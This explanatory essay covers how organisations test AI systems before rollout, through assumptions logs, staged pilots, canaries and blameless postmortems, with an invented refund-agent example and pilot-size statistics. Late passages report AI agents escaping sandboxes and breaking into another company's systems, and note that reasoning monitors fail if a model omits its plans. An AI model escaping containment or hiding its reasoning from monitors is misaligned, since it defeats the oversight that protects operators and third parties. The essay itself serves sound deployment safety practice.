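# Assumptions Logs, Small Pilots and Postmortems: How Organisations Test AI Systems Before Wider Rollout

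## What the three procedures are and where they came from

Organisations that release an AI system can use three procedures to catch its failures before many people depend on it. An assumptions log is a written list of what must be true for the system to be safe. In a pilot, a small number of people use the system before everyone else does. A blameless postmortem is a study of what went wrong, written without trying to find a culprit. Flight testers, doctors and the engineers who run large websites developed most of these methods long before anyone applied them to AI.

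Each entry in an assumptions log includes a date, the evidence for the assumption, an accountable owner, and a sign that would show the assumption to be false. A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would overturn the decision to deploy. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that warns that an assumption is failing. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools as well as answering questions), recommends tying assumptions to the claims and evidence they support, since any change to the system can undo them. It recommends recording only the critical assumptions, which seems right because a team could never list everything it believes about its product. Developers can also build the entries into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

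A pilot runs a system in real conditions, with limits on users, time or powers, so that the team can decide whether to expand it. That decision distinguishes a pilot from a slow launch. The team therefore sets a stop rule beforehand, a condition under which it will halt or reverse the pilot, and prepares a rollback, which returns users to the previous version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that somebody must hold explicit authority to stop.

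Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's book on running large systems, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to limit the damage, its causes, and the follow-up work needed to prevent a repeat. In a blameless postmortem, the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. This protection covers honest mistakes but not recklessness or concealment. Google's teams agree in advance on what triggers a postmortem, including when an engineer has to roll back a release or a person notices a fault that the monitoring missed. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, should also be triggers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, proposes also recording repeated retries, unexpected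 stops and human corrections.

### The loop between them, and an invented example

Suppose a firm sells shops an AI agent that replies to their customers and is allowed to issue small refunds. At full rollout, the agent would handle 200,000 conversations a month. The example is invented, but it involves common problems.

Early on, the team writes in its log, "If the agent sends the same refund request twice, the customer gets the money once." Language models sometimes repeat an action when the first attempt times out or returns an unclear answer. For that reason, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, insist that every action available to the support agents at the digital bank Nubank be safe to repeat. The refund team's evidence for its assumption is a payment provider's documentation and one successful test, so the pilot has to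 include real refunds on real payment systems that sometimes time out.

During the pilot, a customer receives the money twice. In the postmortem, the team traces this to a shop with a different payment provider, whose system treats a repeated request as a new one. The engineer who connected the shop followed the checklist, which didn't cover this. So the team strikes out the old entry in the assumptions log and writes a narrower one, stating that the assumption is true for one provider and unknown for the rest. The next pilot can test the other providers.

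Each procedure is less useful without the others. A team with no log would probably measure whatever was easiest, such as customer satisfaction, and a high score from the customer who received two refunds would not reveal the error. A team that skipped the postmortem would recover the money and forget about the error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe much the same cycle for groups of agents, in which each stage of testing checks the assumptions and findings of the previous stage, and teams should investigate any discrepancy before moving on.

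### The ladder of exposure

The forms of testing differ mainly in how many people a failure can reach. In order of rising exposure, the usual ones are these:

| Form | Who can be harmed | What new information it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation: prepared tasks, no real users | Nobody, as long as the test environment is sealed | Whether the system handles the cases its makers thought of |
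| Shadow mode: the system runs on live cases and nobody acts on its output | Customers only indirectly, for example through a leak of their data | What people really ask, and where the system would have acted differently from staff |
| Internal use: the firm's own staff use it | Staff, and anyone whose systems or data it can reach | How it behaves over a long exchange with someone who answers back |
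| Invited testers: a few outsiders who agreed to take part | The testers and the people they deal with | What people do with it who do not know how it works |
| Canary release: a small share of live traffic, compared with the old version | Customers in that share, who may not know they are in it | How often it fails in ordinary use, and what its actions lead to |
| Full rollout | Everyone who uses it or deals with its users | Rare failures, and effects that appear only at scale |

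Offline evaluation and shadow mode come before any pilot in the strict sense, because no user is exposed to the system, but they can still be very useful. Gupta and colleagues scored versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent offline, dropped the unpromising ones, and launched each of the others at 1% of traffic before raising its share. Versions that failed less often offline also tended to satisfy customers more. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one company's agents. The same team notes that live use reveals patterns that offline tests may miss, such as a group of customers who are consistently less satisfied than the rest.

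In shadow mode, a new system records what it would have done while the old one goes on acting. An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions on live users. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls shadow mode passive and A/B tests active. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues ran a simulated robot through six rounds of upgrades. They report that shadow mode revealed 40% of the faults the upgrades introduced, and that tests in an isolated environment had missed these faults. Shadow mode would not reveal the refund agent's double refund, because the customer never sees the agent's answer and so never argues with it, and no payment ever times out.

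It could surface in a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that if a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. With the same failure rate, the refund agent would mishandle 40,000 conversations in a month of full rollout, and 2,000 in a month-long canary at 5%. Both numbers shrink if someone notices early, which depends on the kind of fault. *Canary Release*, an article on the website of the software engineer Martin Fowler, says a canary should finish within minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance. The shorter schedule suits faults that produce error messages. A refund to the wrong person produces none, so the refund team would need a longer canary and some way of checking the refunds themselves.

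*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists other things to limit besides traffic: which tools the agent may use, how many times it may call them, which data it may see and how long it may run. An agent that only summarises documents may need no more than a traffic split. For an agent that changes records, the paper suggests shadow mode or having a person approve each action.

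### Origins in aviation, medicine and software

Test pilots expand a new aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights at which it can safely fly, one step at a time. In 1947 Chuck Yeager was flying the Bell X-1 progressively closer to the speed of sound, Mach 1. EBSCO's *Yeager Breaks the Sound Barrier* recounts that he broke off one flight at Mach 0.88, when a control surface began to vibrate. On the next, at Mach 0.94, his controls stopped working and he had to shut down the engine and glide home. Yeager told the Academy of Achievement that a shock wave had settled on the hinge of the elevator, the flap that points the nose up or down. The team stopped to think, and Jack Ridley, a colleague, proposed steering with the whole horizontal tail surface, which nobody had tried in flight. After more tests Yeager reached Mach 1.06, according to NASA's *Research in Supersonic Flight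 and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*. Test pilots still use much the same method. NASA (2026) flew its quiet supersonic X-59 at Mach 1.1, then days later at Mach 1.4, and still planned months of tests before flying it over towns. Aviation also separated investigating accidents from assigning guilt. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel, first adopted standards for accident inquiries on 11 April 1951, according to the text on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv. The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability.

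Medicine tests new drugs in phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tries it on more patients, up to a few hundred, and phase 3 compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo, often in thousands. Hospitals also use shadow mode for AI, which they call a silent trial. Doctors study failures at morbidity and mortality conferences, which are regular meetings about deaths and complications. *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* traces these to Ernest Codman, an early twentieth-century Boston surgeon who infuriated his colleagues by publishing each surgeon's results on cards. American doctors in training have had to attend such conferences since 1983. Google credits healthcare and avionics with inventing blameless culture, but this overstates healthcare's role. Codman's cards assigned blame, and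 *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* describes meetings that traditionally focused on individual mistakes and often made a culture of shame worse. *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Pang, Rousseau-Blass and Pang, 2018) does find that the meetings have moved over time towards structured analysis by people from several disciplines.

Software engineers had a different problem: they changed their systems constantly. Google attributes most of its incidents to new versions of programs or new settings, so it deploys a change to part of a service for a limited time, compares that part with the rest, and then decides whether to continue. This is called canarying, after the canaries that miners carried underground because the birds succumbed to gas before people did. IMVU, an online chat company, used a system that monitored business figures and automatically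 rolled back a release when they got significantly worse. The phrase "blameless postmortem" may come from the online marketplace Etsy. In a comment on The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, a reader who wrote an Etsy engineering post that Google cites says he coined it.

### Why AI strains the borrowed methods

A conventional program, given the same input in the same state, returns the same output. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, treats this as the premise of software testing, but it doesn't hold for AI systems. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the refund agent may refuse a doubtful claim on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday. Because one passed test shows little, testers have to repeat the same case many times and settle for an acceptable failure rate. Reid and colleagues warn that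 rare failures can go undetected even in repeated simulation.

Engineers also cannot write down in full what the system should do. They can specify thresholds on a set of sample cases, but the behaviour between those cases depends on the code, the data, the model and the wording of its instructions together. Nubank had this problem when it moved an agent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5. According to Gupta and colleagues, the older model had looked up the customer's details before replying even though no instruction required it. The newer model followed instructions more strictly and skipped the lookup until the team added a line requiring it. The upgrade had invalidated an assumption that nobody had needed to write down. Reid and colleagues say that anyone who rewords an agent's instructions or gives it a new tool is in effect testing a different agent. Conditions in the world can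 also change while the software stays the same. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a canary comparison may then take place under changing conditions, and that researchers have given this problem little formal treatment.

Mistakes in software can also spread quickly. Airlines receive a new type of aircraft one at a time, and doctors prescribe a new drug patient by patient, so others can learn from early problems. A software update can reach every user in minutes, and Google notes that releasing it everywhere at once spreads its defects everywhere too. AI adds to this risk because a single model may replace hundreds of separate human judgements. If the refund agent misreads a certain kind of complaint, it does so in every shop on the same afternoon, whereas human clerks would have made different mistakes.

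Agents pose the hardest difficulty because their actions outlast the version that took them. Qin and colleagues note that engineers designed canary releases and similar patterns for web services that keep no memory between requests. Returning such a service to its old version undoes most of the damage, but rolling back the refund agent doesn't recover the money it paid out. The team would need a way to reverse payments and a record of every step the agent took. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that nobody can debug a failure afterwards without such a record. The team could also have a clerk approve every refund during the pilot, but Reid and colleagues warn that closer human oversight in a pilot can mask problems that emerge once people step back. A clerk who quietly corrects the agent's mistakes makes the pilot look better than the rollout will be. Removing the clerk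 would also change the system, so the team would have to pilot that change too.

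## How an assumptions log works

Planning around a list of assumptions comes largely from RAND, an American research institute that advised the US Army as the Cold War ended. Army planners had been extending current trends into a single likely future, which stopped making sense once the Soviet empire collapsed. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting from the plan instead, working out what has to be true for it to succeed, and then monitoring those conditions. They meant the method for plans that already exist, so it suits a team that has built an AI system and now wants to release it.

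### Finding the assumptions that matter

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. They left truth out of the definition because people disagree about which assertions are facts. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" looks like a fact, but somebody arrived at the number indirectly. The refund team from the earlier example could also disagree about whether "the payment provider ignores repeated requests" is a fact, but under this definition it goes in the log either way.

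The 1993 report called load-bearing assumptions "important"; Dewar introduced the newer name in *Assumption-Based Planning*, his 2002 book on the method. The effectiveness of American long-range weapons was a load-bearing assumption for the Army. The Army had also spent a great deal on preparing to fight alongside allies, but their presence was not a load-bearing assumption, because its operations would have stayed the same if it had to fight alone.

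Planners leave many of their assumptions unwritten. Dewar and colleagues find them by looking at each choice in the plan and asking what about the world would make it the right one. "We will stress offensive operations" depends on some belief about the enemy, but "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals no assumptions, because no army would plan for bad ones. Similarly, "the agent may refund $30 without approval" depends on beliefs about customers, shops and the agent's judgement, while "the agent will be helpful" is too general to reveal any. When the RAND researchers went through a draft of Army doctrine with its writers, they agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. In the sample they published, only the unstated ones arguably passed their test of importance.

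The team next asks which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the planning period. Any assumption can fail eventually, so the team has to set the period first. Finding the assumptions takes people who know the organisation well, but Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may be better at imagining what could break them. In their work for the Army, they asked 16 experts to pretend they had slept for 30 years and to ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. One expert asked whether projectile weapons were still the main force on the battlefield, which suggests that the expert suspected they might not be.

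Dewar and colleagues say 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many, but they advise shortening the list late and only with the leadership's agreement, because the judgements an organisation has come to treat as facts are the most likely to hurt it. A small team can collect assumptions widely for a day or two and then monitor only those that are load-bearing and vulnerable.

### Signposts and prepared responses

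A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. The RAND researchers found such signposts easier to identify for technology than for politics. If a rival demonstrated a way to detect stealth aircraft, the Army would know that one of its assumptions was weakening, and roughly how long it had before the rival could field the equipment. If the United Nations sent troops to a conflict, that might mean it was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, or it might mean very little. For the refund agent, a supplier's notice that it will retire a model on a given date is a clear signpost. A dip in customer satisfaction is less clear because it could have many causes.

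The team then plans two kinds of response. A shaping action makes an assumption less likely to fail, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar gives the example of someone with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. As a shaping action, the refund team could put a unique number on every refund so that a provider can recognise a repeat. As a hedging action, it could agree with the provider how to reverse a payment.

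Hedges are harder to think of. Dewar and colleagues recommend imagining in detail a world where the assumption has already failed and asking what people there would wish they had done. They took the idea partly from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for North Atlantic gas. Shell's planners imagined a reformed Soviet Union selling cheap gas to Europe, and the company worked harder to reduce the platform's cost.

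No team can carry out every action at once, so the 1993 report includes a rule for deciding which can wait. An action can wait if the team will get a warning early enough to complete it, or if the team could complete it fast enough after the failure. Otherwise the team should act now. The refund team would get no warning of a double payment. It can switch refunds off within minutes, so that step can wait until one happens, but an agreement on reversing payments might take weeks to negotiate and needs to be in place before the pilot starts.

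### Deriving warning signs from a hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapted RAND's method to industrial safety. Industrial companies tend to monitor a few general signs, such as maintenance backlogs, or to measure everything. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle before it lost Columbia, and that none of them helped to predict the loss. Leveson proposes deriving the warning signs from the assumptions that engineers relied on when they judged the system safe. These assumptions concern the original design, whether people will build and run the system as the designers expected, and whether later changes will undermine what the designers believed.

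Leveson finds the assumptions with a hazard analysis called STPA. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for practitioners. The analyst maps who controls what, including managers, and asks how each act of control could go wrong. For example, after the Columbia accident, NASA set up an independent authority to approve exceptions to its technical requirements. Engineers might work around it if approvals took too long, so Leveson suggests tracking how long approvals take, making one person responsible for collecting the figures, and finding out why if the time increases.

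For each indicator, she wants a record of the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check that assumption, and what they will do if it has failed. Managers should decide on the response in advance, because people under pressure find ways to ignore bad news. Before the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, the operators of the Union Carbide plant switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool. They then raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, and so lost their early warning.

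Dewar and colleagues at RAND allow planners to shorten a list by dropping the assumptions that are least likely to fail. Leveson asks only whether an assumption could fail, because engineers estimate the odds badly for anything new. Boeing estimated that its 787 airliner would have one battery failure every 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Leveson's approach produces longer lists, although she argues that occasionally checking an assumption takes little effort. A small AI team will still have to rank its entries, but it could review improbable ones less often instead of deleting them.

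There is some evidence that the method finds useful warning signs. Researchers applied an extension of it to a drinking-water plant and identified 43 signs, only six of which the staff already used. The plant adopted 14. Leveson doesn't report whether these prevented any accidents, and she calls for more careful evaluation of her approach. Dewar and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

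### A log for the refund agent

The refund team's log might look like this on 1 June, after the double refund and before the firm connects more shops. Provider A is the payment company whose system handled repeated requests correctly. A clerk now approves any refund above $30. All the details are invented.

| Assumption | Evidence | What would show it false | Signpost | Owner | Review date | Action if false |
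|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A pays once when the agent repeats a request | Provider's documentation; 40 timed-out refunds in the pilot, each paid once | A daily check of the provider's records finds a double payment | Provider A announces a change to its system | Payments engineer | 1 July, and before any new provider | Switch off refunds at all shops using provider A |
| When a customer repeats a refused claim, the agent refuses again at least 99 times in 100 | 500 scripted conversations | Clerks check 200 such conversations and find more than two refunds | Refunds become more common in long conversations | Head of support | 15 June | Send repeated claims to a clerk |
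| The agent has each shop's current refund policy | Shops confirmed their policies when they joined | The agent's copy differs from the shop's website | A shop announces a sale | Account manager | Every Monday | Stop refunds at that shop until someone corrects the copy |
| The agent runs on the model that the team tested | Version number fixed in the settings | Records show a different version | The supplier announces a retirement date | Lead developer | 1 July | Roll back, or repeat the tests and the pilot |
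| Clerks catch wrong refunds above $30 | None yet | Clerks approve more than one in 20 wrong claims planted as a test | Average approval time falls below 15 seconds | Support team leader | 8 June | Stop refunds above $30 |
| The firm can reverse a wrong refund within two days | Contract with provider A; three successful reversals | A reversal fails or takes longer | Reversals start to slow down | Finance manager | 1 July | Cap the agent's total refunds per day |

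The third column lists what would prove an assumption wrong, such as a double payment for the first entry. The fourth lists signs that the evidence may soon be out of date, such as an announcement from provider A. The log also shows that the fifth entry has no evidence, even though the firm is relying on those clerks to limit its losses.

The second entry originally read "The agent copes well with angry customers." Nobody on the team could say what would prove that wrong. A soothing reply that gives money away might count as coping well, and so might a correct refusal that makes the customer angrier. The team therefore asked what the rollout depended on. It depended on the agent not giving money away, because the shops will lose a lot if customers learn that it gives in when they insist. The team rewrote the entry to specify a situation, a rate and a way of checking. The new entry doesn't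 cover whether the agent passes threatening messages to a person. If the rollout depends on that too, it needs its own entry.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A team can write an assumption down, test it, and still be badly wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The sensor reading was wrong on two flights, and both crashed. A Lion Air flight went down off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

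Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately readjust the tail to relieve the force on the controls and follow memorised emergency procedures. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they agreed with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

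Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, where engineers moved the simulated tail as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in a real aircraft also affects other instruments' readings. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts appeared because the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side differed from those on the other side. MCAS could also push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, but the aircraft was still set nose-down and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. Flight data suggest they had restored the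 power by about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS activated once more.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. The four assumptions depended on an unlisted fifth, namely that the fault would occur in isolation. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop better ways to validate such assumptions. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported that the available methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

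The refund team could easily make the same mistake with its clerks. Planting a wrong claim in a quiet queue tests whether a clerk can spot it, but during a real payment failure the same clerk might face a hundred complaints, a stream of error messages and several shop owners on the phone. The evidence column should therefore record each test's conditions as well as its result, and the team should run this test on a busy afternoon with a simulated outage.

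### Assumptions in safety cases

Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A log lists assumptions, whereas a safety case attaches each one to the step of the argument that depends on it. Suppose the refund team claims that wrong refunds will cost shops less than $2,000 a month in total, and supports this with three smaller claims: the agent rarely approves a bad request, a repeated request is paid only once, and clerks catch the large mistakes.

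This structure shows which claims a change would undermine. If the firm connects a shop that uses another payment provider, the claim about repeated requests is no longer supported, and neither is the main claim, even though the agent's test results are as good as before. Switching to a new language model would weaken the case more, because the test results describe the old model and the clerks have learned to look for its mistakes. Each assumption in a safety case should therefore come with a list of the changes that would void it.

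Developers of the most capable models have only recently begun to work this way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

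Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's review procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety rules for AI training"), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Someone who did not write the safety case for a training run looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If anyone later discovers a problem that might void the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run, which serves the same purpose as the "action if false" column of an assumptions log.

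Some of these assumptions depend on how capable the model is, so the evidence for them goes out of date as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers should not rely on sandboxes (sealed test environments) alone to contain highly capable models. A sandbox's past success is evidence only about the models that have tried to escape it. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its sandboxes. The company also relies on monitors that look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, but these work less well if the model leaves its plans out of that reasoning. It therefore measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, during training and again before deployment, and a fall in that reliability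 would be a good signpost.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if fully implemented. Its weakest point looks like the reviewers' lack of independence. Those with vetoes include OpenAI's heads of research and safety and its chief scientist, who all work for a company that wants to release models. Leveson recommends that people outside the project monitor its assumptions, for a similar reason. OpenAI's plan does give an internal oversight body access to the safety case and promises auditors enough access to check it. The dissenting report could also help if its author can delay an expensive run without damaging their career.

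### Assumptions that nobody knows they are making

In ordinary machine-learning work, record-keeping seems to be much looser. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, 2025) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, who recorded their assumptions "nebulously" and often dealt with them only in reaction to events. *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examines only assumptions that developers stated themselves. Neither kind of study can show whether teams with better logs have fewer failures.

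The main objection to keeping a log is that people can't record assumptions they don't know they are making. Dewar and colleagues accept that a team can never know when its list is complete. They recommend repeating the exercise and involving more people. A team might also try a premortem, in which people imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. Researchers have tested this related exercise in experiments. Dewar suggests handing the list to a newcomer with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because people enjoy adding something obvious that the experts missed. He recalls telling a manufacturer's head of planning in late 2000 that the company's plans seemed to depend on continued economic growth. The man was taken aback, but the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn, so the discovery was of little use. This anecdote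 also comes from the method's inventor.

Defenders of the log can reply that pilots and postmortems will supply the missing entries. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. We have only OpenAI's account of this, but it is how logs, pilots and postmortems are supposed to work together.

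The 737 MAX is a harder case for this reply. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same faulty reading. A different crew struggled with MCAS, eventually cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, according to the NTSB's account, which does not mention him reporting the repeated nose-down movements. The aircraft crashed on its next flight. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots which switches to use. This first official correction still relied on pilots to recognise the fault among the other alerts and respond correctly, an assumption that the near miss and the crash had each exposed. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later.

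Leveson recommends that when an incident comes without warning, the team should add the missing assumption and find out why it was missing, because the same oversight may have led the team to miss others. The refund team left out differences between payment providers because it had written its checklist while connecting the first one. It should now check what else it copied from that provider, such as the rules on currencies or partial refunds.

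A team that relies on a pilot to reveal what is missing from the log is also assuming that somebody will notice the first failure and that it will be small enough to repair. The refund team can make this likely by capping refunds and comparing its records with the provider's every day. The assumption is much less safe for a model that can break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, when the failure reached another company.

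## What a pilot of a given size can show

Whether a pilot reveals a missing assumption depends largely on how many cases it covers. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 conversations in a pilot and makes no wrong refunds. The team wants to know what this implies for full rollout, when the agent will handle 200,000 conversations a month.

### What a clean pilot rules out

Let p be the agent's real failure rate, and assume for now that conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in the next no more likely. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the one for which

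(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

For the refund agent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which would mean 600 wrong refunds a month at full rollout. The real rate could be zero, but people sometimes mistake the upper limit for an estimate. Drug regulators recommend using the rule to describe how common a side effect is when it was discovered only after the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

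The 5% is also a choice, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels of confidence. At 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6. A failure during the pilot also raises the ceiling. At 95% confidence, the ceiling is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

The team can also calculate how likely a pilot of size n is to reveal a fault with a known rate p. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows both calculations.

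| Clean pilot conversations | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a month at that rate | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 95% |

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would cause 20 failures a month at full rollout, and a pilot of 1,000 conversations would miss it nine times out of ten.

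All these figures assume that the team notices every failure. When a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the refund team's checks catch only half of the wrong refunds and find none in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

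It makes sense to decide first what the pilot has to show. The team's safety case claimed that wrong refunds would cost shops less than $2,000 a month. If the average wrong refund is $20, the limit is 100 a month in 200,000 conversations, or 0.05%. The team would need a pilot of 6,000 conversations with no wrong refunds to support the claim.

For very rare and serious failures, the required numbers become impractically large. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to travel without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years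 to cover it. Some comparisons Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Waiting for such evidence can also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that imperfect cars might improve faster on the road, and so save more lives overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against them. Developers who can't collect enough miles have to rely on other evidence, such as simulations and the arguments in a safety case.

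### When conversations fail together

Real conversations are not independent. If the agent has an outdated copy of one shop's refund policy, it may fail repeatedly at that shop and nowhere else. Twenty conversations from one shop therefore provide less information than twenty from different shops.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Suppose each shop has m conversations, the outcome of each has variance v, and any two outcomes from the same shop have correlation r. An r of 0 means that the conversations are independent, and an r of 1 means that they all succeed or all fail together. The variance of a shop's total number of failures is mv, plus rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of conversations. Dividing by mv, the variance if they were independent, gives

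design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

If the pilot's 1,000 conversations come from 50 shops with 20 each, and r is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the conversations count as about 208 independent ones. The ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.4%, or almost 2,900 wrong refunds a month. Supporting the $2,000 claim would take 28,800 clean conversations from 1,440 shops.

Running the pilot for longer at the same 50 shops would help very little, because as m grows, the effective number of conversations approaches 50/0.2 = 250 and never exceeds it. The team would do better to spread the 1,000 conversations over 200 shops with five each, which reduces the design effect to 1.8 and the ceiling to about 0.5%.

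A pilot with no failures can't be used to estimate r, so the team has to take a value from earlier faults or try several. In the worst case, r = 1, the 50 shops provide only as much evidence as 50 independent conversations. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also warns against treating several test cases from one user's session as independent.

### Comparing a canary with the old version

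Many pilots have some failures, and the team has to decide whether the new version is worse than the old one. A canary release is designed to help with that decision. The metric should be close to the harm that matters, and the team should be able to measure it soon enough to act. Customer satisfaction is not close enough to that harm, as the double refund showed. A ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025 had also done well in an A/B test.

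*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes Uber's system for automated canaries. The system monitors measures such as the share of app sessions that crash or end in an order. In an example rollout, 1% of users get the new feature on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone.

At each stage before the last, the system compares the users who have the new feature with a randomly chosen control group of the same size, and ignores everyone else. Suppose 1% of users have the new feature on Monday and 50% on Saturday, and every version crashes more often on Saturdays. If the control group were everyone without the feature, most of the data on the new feature would come from Saturday and most of the data on the old version from Monday, so the new feature would look worse even if it were just as good. Keeping the groups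 the same size at every stage prevents this. At 100% there is no control group, so any fault that appears only then is harder to trace to the new feature.

At 5% of traffic, the new refund agent would receive 10,000 conversations a month, or about 14 an hour. If it failed in one conversation in five, as in the earlier example, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within the first hour.

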